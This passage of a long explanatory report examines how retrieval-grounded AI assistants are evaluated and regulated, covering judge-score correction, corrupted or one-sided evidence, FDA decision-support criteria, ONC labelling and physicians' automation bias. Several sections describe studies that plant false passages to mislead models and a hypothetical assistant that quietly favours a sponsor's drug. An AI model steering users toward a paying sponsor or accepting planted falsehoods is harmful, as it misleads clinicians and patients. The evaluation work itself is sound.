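The corrected score is about 93%, so the judge made the assistant look slightly worse than it was. Because most of the answers are good, the judge wrongly fails more good answers (4.7% of all answers) than it wrongly passes bad ones (1.3%). The same judge would make a weak assistant look better than it was. If only half of the assistant's answers were good, the judge would pass 57.5% of all its answers.

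*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from the statistics of imperfect screening tests. The method estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked, and includes the uncertainty in those estimates in the margin of error. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad answers, the paper's variance formula gives a margin of about six points either side of the 93%. Most of that margin comes from the small calibration set, so running the judge on thousands more answers would barely narrow it. A bank that reports the 93% in its approval file should include the margin too.

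The correction still holds even if the new test has a different mix of good and bad answers, but not if the judge's error rates change. They might change when a vendor switches models, because the new model makes different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that a small leftover bias can reverse the order of two nearly equal systems. On one set of human preferences, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat using the same number of human labels to mark answers directly, though a judge did on an easier task.

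Correcting the total does not correct the verdicts on individual answers. In the example, nearly half the answers that the judge marked as failures were good.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a vendor reports that an assistant gave no dangerous answers to 300 test questions. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests approximates this upper limit.

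A hospital whose staff ask 500 questions a day could therefore get up to five dangerous answers a day, and that would still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean results. If the judge overlooks one dangerous answer in five, the limit from 300 tests rises to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those that staff will ask. If none of the 300 concerned a patient with weak kidneys, the result is very little evidence that answers about such patients are safe.

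### When the documents and the model disagree

Faithfulness rewards an assistant for following its passages. A hospital wants this when a new guideline contradicts what the model learned in training, but not when the passage is wrong. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of wrong passages by altering the evidence for 2,250 questions, for example by swapping a name or contradicting a key fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 63.0% with the altered ones. In a harsher test of 500 questions, the only passage supplied stated a popular misconception, and accuracy was 15.0%. The researchers did not test the model on those 500 questions without the passage, so it's unclear how much the passage lowered accuracy.

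They then made the model work through the conflict by writing down the answer the passages implied and its own answer, comparing the two, and finding and resolving the disputed premise. Accuracy on the altered evidence rose to 78.1%, but accuracy on the original evidence fell to 67.2%. On those figures, the procedure improves overall accuracy only if the evidence is corrupted for more than half of all questions, and a hospital with that much corrupted evidence should repair its corpus instead.

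Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written steps show how it chose between its sources. They inserted a false line into the steps, stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same line hardly changed the accuracy of three Claude models, although the step-by-step procedure had slightly improved their accuracy too. The steps may have had little to do with the Claude models' answers. The inserted line was partly an instruction, so even Gemini's drop may overstate how much it relied on the steps. Removing or replacing the passages is therefore a better test of which source produced an answer than reading the model's explanation.

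An answer can score well on faithfulness even when the evidence behind it is nonsensical or dangerous. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took questions about real clinical trials and replaced the treatments with nonsense words or toxic substances, in both the question and the evidence. The models tested, including several leading ones, overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats.

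*IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, reports more favourable results. When its search failed to find the right documents, leading models gave fewer correct answers but did not invent more, and those that already knew the answer tended to trust their own knowledge over the passages. Models trained to reason step by step coped best. The findings are compatible if current models are good at ignoring irrelevant passages but much worse at rejecting passages that directly assert something false. Vendors can reduce the second problem. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small addition to the model that reduced how often misleading passages overrode the model by 29.3 percentage points.

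### Six favourable trials out of ten

None of the tests so far would detect a corpus that is accurate but one-sided. In an invented case, ten trials of equal size have tested a painkiller. In six, it lowered pain scores by ten points more than a placebo, and in the other four it made no difference. The assistant's corpus contains only the six favourable trials. When a doctor asks whether the drug works, the search returns one passage from each trial, and the assistant writes an answer with five claims, each with a citation that supports it.

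| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | 6 of 6 passages are relevant | 100% |
| Retrieval recall within the corpus | 6 of 6 relevant passages found | 100% |
| Faithfulness | 5 of 5 claims supported | 100% |
| Citation precision | 5 of 5 citations support their claims | 100% |
| Coverage of the literature | 6 of 10 trials found | 60% |

The assistant reports a benefit of ten points, while the average over all ten trials is six. A better model or search engine would give the same answer, because four of the trials are missing from the document set. The vendor may have licensed a cheap set of journals that happened to lack them, or the drug's maker may have chosen the set, and the first four scores would be the same in both cases.

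Evaluators can catch omissions by scoring completeness against a reference set from outside the corpus, as in the last row. Kim and colleagues did this with a list of required statements and found a tension between completeness and faithfulness. When no retrieved passage supported a required statement, GPT-4o still included it 62.1% of the time, presumably from memory. A faithfulness judge would mark those statements as unsupported, so an institution that pushes its vendor towards perfect faithfulness may lose true and necessary information whenever the corpus has a gap.

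The two kinds of score can differ widely. In one of the 2025 exercises that the *Insider Knowledge* system entered, versions with near-perfect citation support covered only about 27 to 33% of the facts that human assessors had listed as expected. It is hard to decide who should write such a list. If the four unfavourable trials were never published, a list built from journals will miss them too, and a vendor that sees the list in advance can load exactly the documents needed to cover it.

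These measures also miss differences in framing. "Halves the risk of a stroke" and "lowers the risk from two in a thousand to one in a thousand" can both be faithful to the same passage, but a doctor or patient may react to them very differently. Recommendations can also be excluded before scoring. Kim and colleagues, for instance, excluded statements that nobody could objectively verify, which might well include "a sensible first choice". DeepTRACE is meant to score one-sidedness and overconfidence, but it uses a language model to decide what counts as balanced.

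Testers can check an assistant's choice of sources by grading the sources themselves as well as the support they give. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits each answer into small claims and records whether the source behind each one is credible. This method would catch an assistant that faithfully repeats a disreputable website, but it would miss the painkiller answer, since all six trials could come from excellent journals.

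Whether an answer serves its purpose can be even harder to measure, because some measures give higher scores to answers that serve the wrong purpose. Ragas includes a score called answer relevance. To calculate it, a model reads the answer, guesses what question it responds to, and compares the guess with the real question. The score is meant to fall if the answer is incomplete. The full solution to the pupil's homework equation would score well. A tutor's hint, such as asking what the pupil could subtract from both sides, would probably score lower, even though the teacher would prefer it.

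Paired prompts, like those Omar's team used for drug advertisements, can test purpose more directly. A bank could give its assistant the same saver and the same two funds twice, telling it once that the bank earns more from the first fund and once that it earns more from the second. Suppose the assistant changes its recommendation in 40 of 300 pairs, choosing the more profitable fund both times in 30 of them and the less profitable one both times in the other 10. If the bank's profit had no effect, those 40 switches should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. The bank needs to count switches in both directions because models sometimes vary their answers at random.

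But if the vendor had left every low-cost fund out of the corpus, the saver would get the same poor choice in both versions, and the assistant would pass. To find that fault, the bank would have to compare the corpus with a list of funds compiled by someone other than the vendor.

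## What must clinical decision support show before clinicians may rely on it?

If a medical assistant falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, no US federal rule requires its vendor to run tests like these before doctors use it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set that boundary for clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA published its current interpretation of the boundary on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

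### The four criteria

CDS software is not a device if it meets all four of the statute's criteria. In plain terms:

1. It does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
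3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when they decide about a patient.

The criteria concern what the vendor intends the software to do, and none sets a minimum accuracy. However, the statute allows the health secretary to bring a product back under device law, after giving notice and taking comments, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

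### What changed from 2022

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one answer instead of a list of options. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment goes beyond a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion, which means the product is still legally a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The FDA could reverse this policy by revising its guidance, without a change in the law.

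FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this perhaps the most significant change, and "a bit confusing". The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should judge when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The agency's examples only partly help. In one, software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which is a strict test. In another, software recommends one specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors in that situation often have several reasonable options. A vendor that relied on the antibiotic example could present one drug where a guideline allows three.

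The FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason for software to fail the criterion on recommendations. The National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. Dropping urgency from the recommendations criterion has a limited effect, because urgency still counts under the criterion on independent review, and software must meet all four criteria.

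### Putting the blood thinner question through the criteria

Suppose a doctor types in that the patient is 78 and has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and weak kidneys, and the assistant answers from guidelines. A written diagnosis and a single blood test result count as medical information, so the software meets the criterion on images and signals. It would fail if it also read the patient's heart monitor trace. Small differences can decide whether software meets the criterion, as these pairs from the FDA's examples show.

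| The FDA does not regulate, or chooses not to | The FDA regulates as a device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking treatments for atrial fibrillation, using the diagnosis in a heart-monitor report | Diagnosing atrial fibrillation from five heartbeat intervals in monitor data | A written finding or a pattern |
| Suggesting several intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood results | Estimating the size of a heart attack from repeated blood readings over 24 hours | Separate results or a pattern |
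| Predicting a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicting the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Time to review |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury | Time to review |

An assistant with access to the whole patient record could cross this line while answering an ordinary question. In the agentic version, the model selects what to look up. The vendor would therefore have to either stop it from interpreting heart traces or closely spaced readings, or accept that the product is a medical device.

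Meeting the criterion on medical information depends on the quality of the sources. The FDA wants "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of patient facts to care. These sources reflect widely recognised medical or scientific knowledge that is supported by evidence, and include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks, and reference works from accredited institutions or government agencies. A genetic variant with no established link to the diagnosis would not qualify. Other material, such as the documents in a corpus, must be peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines or information similarly verified as accurate, reliable and supported by evidence.

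Most of a hospital assistant's corpus would pass. The FDA's examples of non-device CDS include software that reports a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it stocks. A drug maker's brochure probably would not pass. Claims that come from the model's training rather than its documents are harder to classify, because they have no source that the vendor can verify. In one FDA example, software counts as a device when it drafts a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. The agency has not explained how it would treat an answer that mixes cited passages with claims from training.

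An accepted source can also be out of date. For software that advises on drugs, the FDA says vendors should keep the information current, show its source prominently and give users a way to get the latest version. This would help a doctor whose assistant still uses last year's guideline, but only if the doctor checks the latest version.

The FDA also expects the information not to omit anything material. This requirement comes closest to ruling out the painkiller corpus with six favourable trials out of ten, which scored 100% on every measure of grounding. If the other four trials had been published, a corpus without them would arguably omit material information, and the assistant would then be a device. But the FDA does not define "material" or say who should check, and each of the six papers might be complete in itself. The vendor judges before sale whether anything material is missing,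 and if it concludes that nothing is, it need not submit anything to the FDA.

### One drug or a list?

In the invented case, the doctor asked which blood thinner to start and at what dose, which invites a single answer, but the guideline recommends the sponsor's drug and an older, cheaper one equally. An assistant that named only the sponsor's drug would give a specific treatment output, and the FDA's enforcement discretion would not cover it, because two options are appropriate. The vendor would have to make the assistant list both to stay outside device law. Because a language model can word the same answer differently each time, the vendor would need to test an instruction to list the options over many questions.

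The requirement to list options limits how far an assistant can steer a doctor. But the FDA accepts a prioritised list, so the assistant could put the sponsor's drug first every time and still meet the criterion on recommendations. The criterion on independent review covers the vendor's reasons for the order.

### What the doctor must be able to see

To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that the vendor disclose:

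- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- for the patient in question, the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values.

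Vendors may use other approaches if these also let the clinician review the basis for the recommendation. For the 78-year-old, a good answer would name the guideline and its date, show which of its criteria the patient meets, and warn the doctor if the record contains no recent kidney test. The FDA asks vendors to put the information that matters most to the decision first, so that the doctor is not overwhelmed by detail.

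The agency illustrates the standard with two products that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. One, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, is not a device. It shows the clinician how the vendor selected the studies, provides the full reports with a short summary of each study's strength, explains the basis for the ranking, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. It also includes the warnings from the drugs' approved labelling.

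The other program ranks treatments for depression and is a device. The vendor has stated the intended use, users and patients. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician can see which facts the software took from the patient's record. But the clinician cannot open the full study reports, and the software does not show which studies best match the patient or point out other considerations, such as the drugs' warnings. The FDA concludes that the clinician cannot independently review the basis for the ranking.

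The depression example shows that a list of citations is not enough for a retrieval-grounded assistant. A psychiatrist who sees ten references under a ranked list of drugs still does not know which of those studies included patients like theirs, or why one drug came first. A vendor that ranked drugs partly by what their makers paid would have to disclose that to explain its ranking honestly. However, the FDA's recommended disclosures do not include who paid for the software, and a clinician cannot tell whether a plausible clinical explanation is the real one.

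The criterion depends on what the vendor intended the product to enable, so a product can meet it even if few doctors ever open a source. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design works, but it does not generally require them.

### Urgent decisions and patients

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion on independent review, however much it discloses, because a clinician with a minute to act cannot read a guideline. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It distinguishes between errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Software that monitors patients for sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a medical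 device, both because the decisions are time-critical and because an alarm is a directive.

The FDA's rule suits software with one task better than an assistant that takes any question. A doctor might ask the assistant on Monday about starting a blood thinner, and on Tuesday about reversing it in a patient who is bleeding heavily. The vendor may state that the product is not for emergencies, which helps the product meet the FDA's criteria because they concern intended use. Doctors may still use it in emergencies. A vendor could make the assistant recognise and decline such questions, but the FDA does not ask for this.

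Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device because Congress limited the exclusion to software for health care professionals. An assistant can therefore be a device when a patient uses it but not when a doctor does, even with the same corpus and accuracy. The limit makes sense if the safeguard is a reader who can judge the evidence. Under separate policies, however, the FDA does not enforce device requirements on some low-risk software for patients.

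### When a drug maker distributes the software

The FDA's guidance does not address the labelling requirements for decision support distributed by or for a drug maker. Drug labelling is a separate body of law about what companies may tell doctors about their products. In draft guidance from 2023, the agency proposed to treat the output of such software as drug labelling. A product can therefore meet all four device criteria and still break the law on drug promotion.

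The device criteria don't cover a vendor's sponsors. This leaves a gap for software like Practice Fusion's, where a sponsor influences clinical content that carries an independent vendor's name. The US government pursued the Practice Fusion scheme under anti-kickback law, years after the alerts began.

### What a device maker has to prove

If the assistant is a device and no exemption or enforcement discretion covers it, its maker needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. Most AI devices so far have used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the maker provides evidence of safety and effectiveness and the FDA sets conditions for products of that type. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with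 clinical trials. An assistant that writes free-text treatment advice has no obvious predecessor, so it would probably use De Novo.

The FDA weighs this evidence against the maker's stated use for the product. A study might compare the blood thinner assistant's recommendations with those of a panel of cardiologists. This would catch wrong doses and missed warnings. But if the panel accepted either of two drugs, the study would not show that the assistant always chose the sponsor's drug, unless its designers had decided to count how often the assistant recommended each one.

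Authorisation applies to the product that the FDA reviewed. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which is slow for software that depends on a frequently updated model. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to agree changes with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The assistant's maker might agree to load each new edition of a guideline, rerun a fixed set of test questions and release the update only if the error rate stays below a set limit.

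A plan for replacing the language model itself would be harder to write, because the vendor doesn't know which of the assistant's behaviours the developer's next model will change. The plan could still require the vendor to repeat the whole validation on the new model, although the FDA might consider the replacement too broad a change to approve in advance.

After release, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. It generally has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if urgent action is needed. Within ten working days, hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. These duties do not apply to software that does not meet the definition of a device.

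Incident reports depend on someone noticing a harm and linking it to the software. That might happen after a tenfold overdose, but it would not happen if the software steadily favored one of two acceptable drugs, because no individual patient would suffer an injury that anyone could report.

### Where the FDA stands on generative AI

The FDA has been gathering advice on generative AI for two years without setting specific rules for it. In November 2024, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed devices that use generative AI. On 30 September 2025, the agency asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, as Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health.

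On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

The FDA's discussion paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Independence ranges from information that directs no action, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. An assistant that lists two blood thinners with their evidence would presumably rank low on independence, and one that tells the doctor to start a particular drug would rank higher. Neither measure clearly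 covers an output that is correct but serves someone else's interest.

The FDA also raises the idea of a file that a model's developer would submit directly to the agency, as Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target*. This could help vendors of such assistants, who all have to answer for a model whose workings the developer keeps private. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

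The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but opposes applying the framework to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Most guideline assistants for doctors would then remain outside the framework. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties, partly because the FDA's paper suggests that the agency could evaluate such devices by their competencies.

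After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Doctors are therefore making heavy use of products such as OpenEvidence without any FDA finding that these products are safe or effective. The agency may also be willing to let some devices reach patients before it reviews them. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot in which makers would prove safety later.

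### The label that is about to disappear

Software that medical device law doesn't cover can still face rules through the electronic health record that contains it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record systems, and hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified systems to give users a plain-language description of the decision support they contain. *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (ONC, 2024) lists 13 items, called source attributes, for tools that apply published evidence and 31 for tools that make predictions from data.

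The label covers matters that the FDA's recommended disclosures leave out. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the bibliographic citation, the developer and the funding source among the label's items. The longer list also covers the tool's intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, how it was validated and how its developers would monitor it. Developers of predictive tools also had to manage the tools' risks.

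According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, large language models probably count as predictive tools under HTI-1, but only when the maker of the certified record system supplies them. A doctor who opens an independent assistant in a browser therefore has no right to a label. When a hospital uses an assistant supplied with its record system, it is entitled to a label, and its staff can at least look up who funded the tool. If a drug maker had paid for the assistant, an honest label would show this even if every answer was accurate.

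In December 2025 the ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in late October. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 first proposed, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But from 28 December 2026 it still drops the requirements for labels and risk management for predictive tools.

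It is less clear whether the 13 items for evidence-based tools, which also include the funder, are removed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the whole paragraph containing both sets of items as removed, but describes the change as one to predictive tools.

The ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the labels during care but replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, some for this reason. Relying on the FDA for safety is also a weak argument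 for the tools that most need a label, since much of the decision support inside health records falls outside the FDA's review.

### The rule against discrimination

The rule that remains comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It applies to health organisations that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, and covers any tool they use to support clinical decisions, whether or not the tool is a medical device or uses AI. Since May 2025, each organisation has had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

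This rule is about how a system treats people, so accurate outputs alone are no defence. But the duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. The health-risk software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, but it disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted the wrong thing. A hospital that searched only for tools that use race would have missed it, although the rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply. A language model is harder to classify because its inputs are whatever the doctor types and the search returns.

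The duty falls on the hospital, which has to get the facts from the vendor. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the office's labels as a help with this duty and encouraged clinicians to ask for them. After 28 December, hospitals will still have the duty but will have less information for meeting it.

The rule also protects only against unequal treatment on the listed grounds, so it would not cover an assistant that steered all patients alike to the sponsor's blood thinner.

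### What is left to the hospital

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. Its most useful advice for a hospital buying an assistant that answers from documents is to test the tool on its own patients and workflows, and to keep checking it after launch, because the vendor's results may not hold there.

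Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. They should also record how often staff override the software and what happens when they do. Under the rules in force in early December, certified record systems must support part of this record-keeping. For evidence-based tools, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes a log that staff can export, containing the suggestion, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the place.

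A Medicare pilot called WISeR illustrates what such records can reveal. It uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, and the vendors earn part of their income from the savings on denied requests. Nonalgorithmic recounts the pilot's early results, which come from records released in October. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). That alone does not prove that the payment scheme biased the software, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person. But it helps an overseer decide where to look, and calculating it requires a record of both the software's decisions and the clinicians'.

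Overrides would reveal less about an assistant that recommends drugs, because a doctor has little reason to override a recommendation for an acceptable drug. The hospital would learn more by asking how the vendor earns money and ranks its sources, and by counting how often the assistant puts each drug first when the guideline treats them as equal. It could also require in the contract that sponsorship not affect the order, and repeat the count after each update.

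## Does human review of the sources catch what tests miss?

Medicine, banking and education all rely on a person to check what an assistant writes. The FDA's criterion on independent review assumes that a clinician can examine the basis for a recommendation, US bank examiners consider how much control a person keeps over a generative AI system, and schools leave the final check to the teacher. In experiments, reviewers catch some false claims, but fewer when the answer looks well sourced. Even opening every source may not reveal that the assistant's selection was one-sided.

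### How automation bias works

Both errors that the FDA associates with automation bias could occur in the blood thinner case. If the assistant gives the dose for healthy kidneys and the doctor prescribes it, the doctor makes an error of commission. If the patient's last kidney test is a year old and the assistant doesn't mention this, a doctor who doesn't order a new test makes an error of omission. Errors of commission are easier to study because a researcher can plant a wrong answer and count how many people adopt it.

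The standard explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced both complacency and uncritical acceptance to how people divide their attention. A doctor with patients waiting attends to whatever seems most likely to go wrong, and a tool that has been right all morning seems safe. People also defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

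*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on mammograms that shows how quickly radiologists can come to trust a tool too much. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, then forty more, of which twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

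### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

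The physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with errors was probably larger. Every participant had access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap may exist because the flawed-advice group missed out on good advice, and the rest because bad advice harmed their reasoning.

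All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training evidently did not fully protect them, and the trial had no untrained comparison group to show whether it helped.

Reviewers also miss ordinary mistakes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Ninety percent of the group considered the drafts trustworthy.

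The format of AI advice may matter more than a general warning to be careful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. They left the model's own mistakes in the advice. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses adopted the top one 63 to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25 to 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so about 30% of the time. The step-by-step group was also the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI.

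If this result holds up, it counts against the FDA's preference for a list of options. But the model made only four to seven mistakes in each format, and not always on the same cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Explanations also don't reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised study, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

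### Why an unread citation reassures people

Few readers use citations to check an AI assistant's answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were presumably trivial, and a doctor choosing a dose has more reason to look. But the 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) seldom opened the references even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was about 12%.

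Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied how citations affect people who don't read them. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer, which had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with links from other people's questions. These random citations still raised trust, though less than valid ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

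Ding and colleagues offer two reasons. People may treat a citation as a sign that someone else vouches for the claim. They may also be reassured that they could check it, even if they don't, since trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. Either reason would apply to a doctor who sees a guideline's name beside a dose and doesn't check the guideline.

### Does showing the sources help people find errors?

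Human review of the sources can catch errors that tests miss. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers included an explanation and whether they included links to three sources.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
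|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while an explanation without sources made them more likely to accept both. But even in the best of the four conditions, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer, and 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Part of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

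People who opened sources also spent longer on each question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 for those who did not. If hospital staff ask 500 questions a day, an extra minute on each adds more than eight hours of work, and a clinical guideline takes longer to check than a trivia question.

In the study closest to the hospital's situation, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a retrieval-grounded assistant's answer and the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported that answer before keeping or changing their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

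The average doesn't show a difference among the cases where the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the passages supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without settling the question, and Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation.

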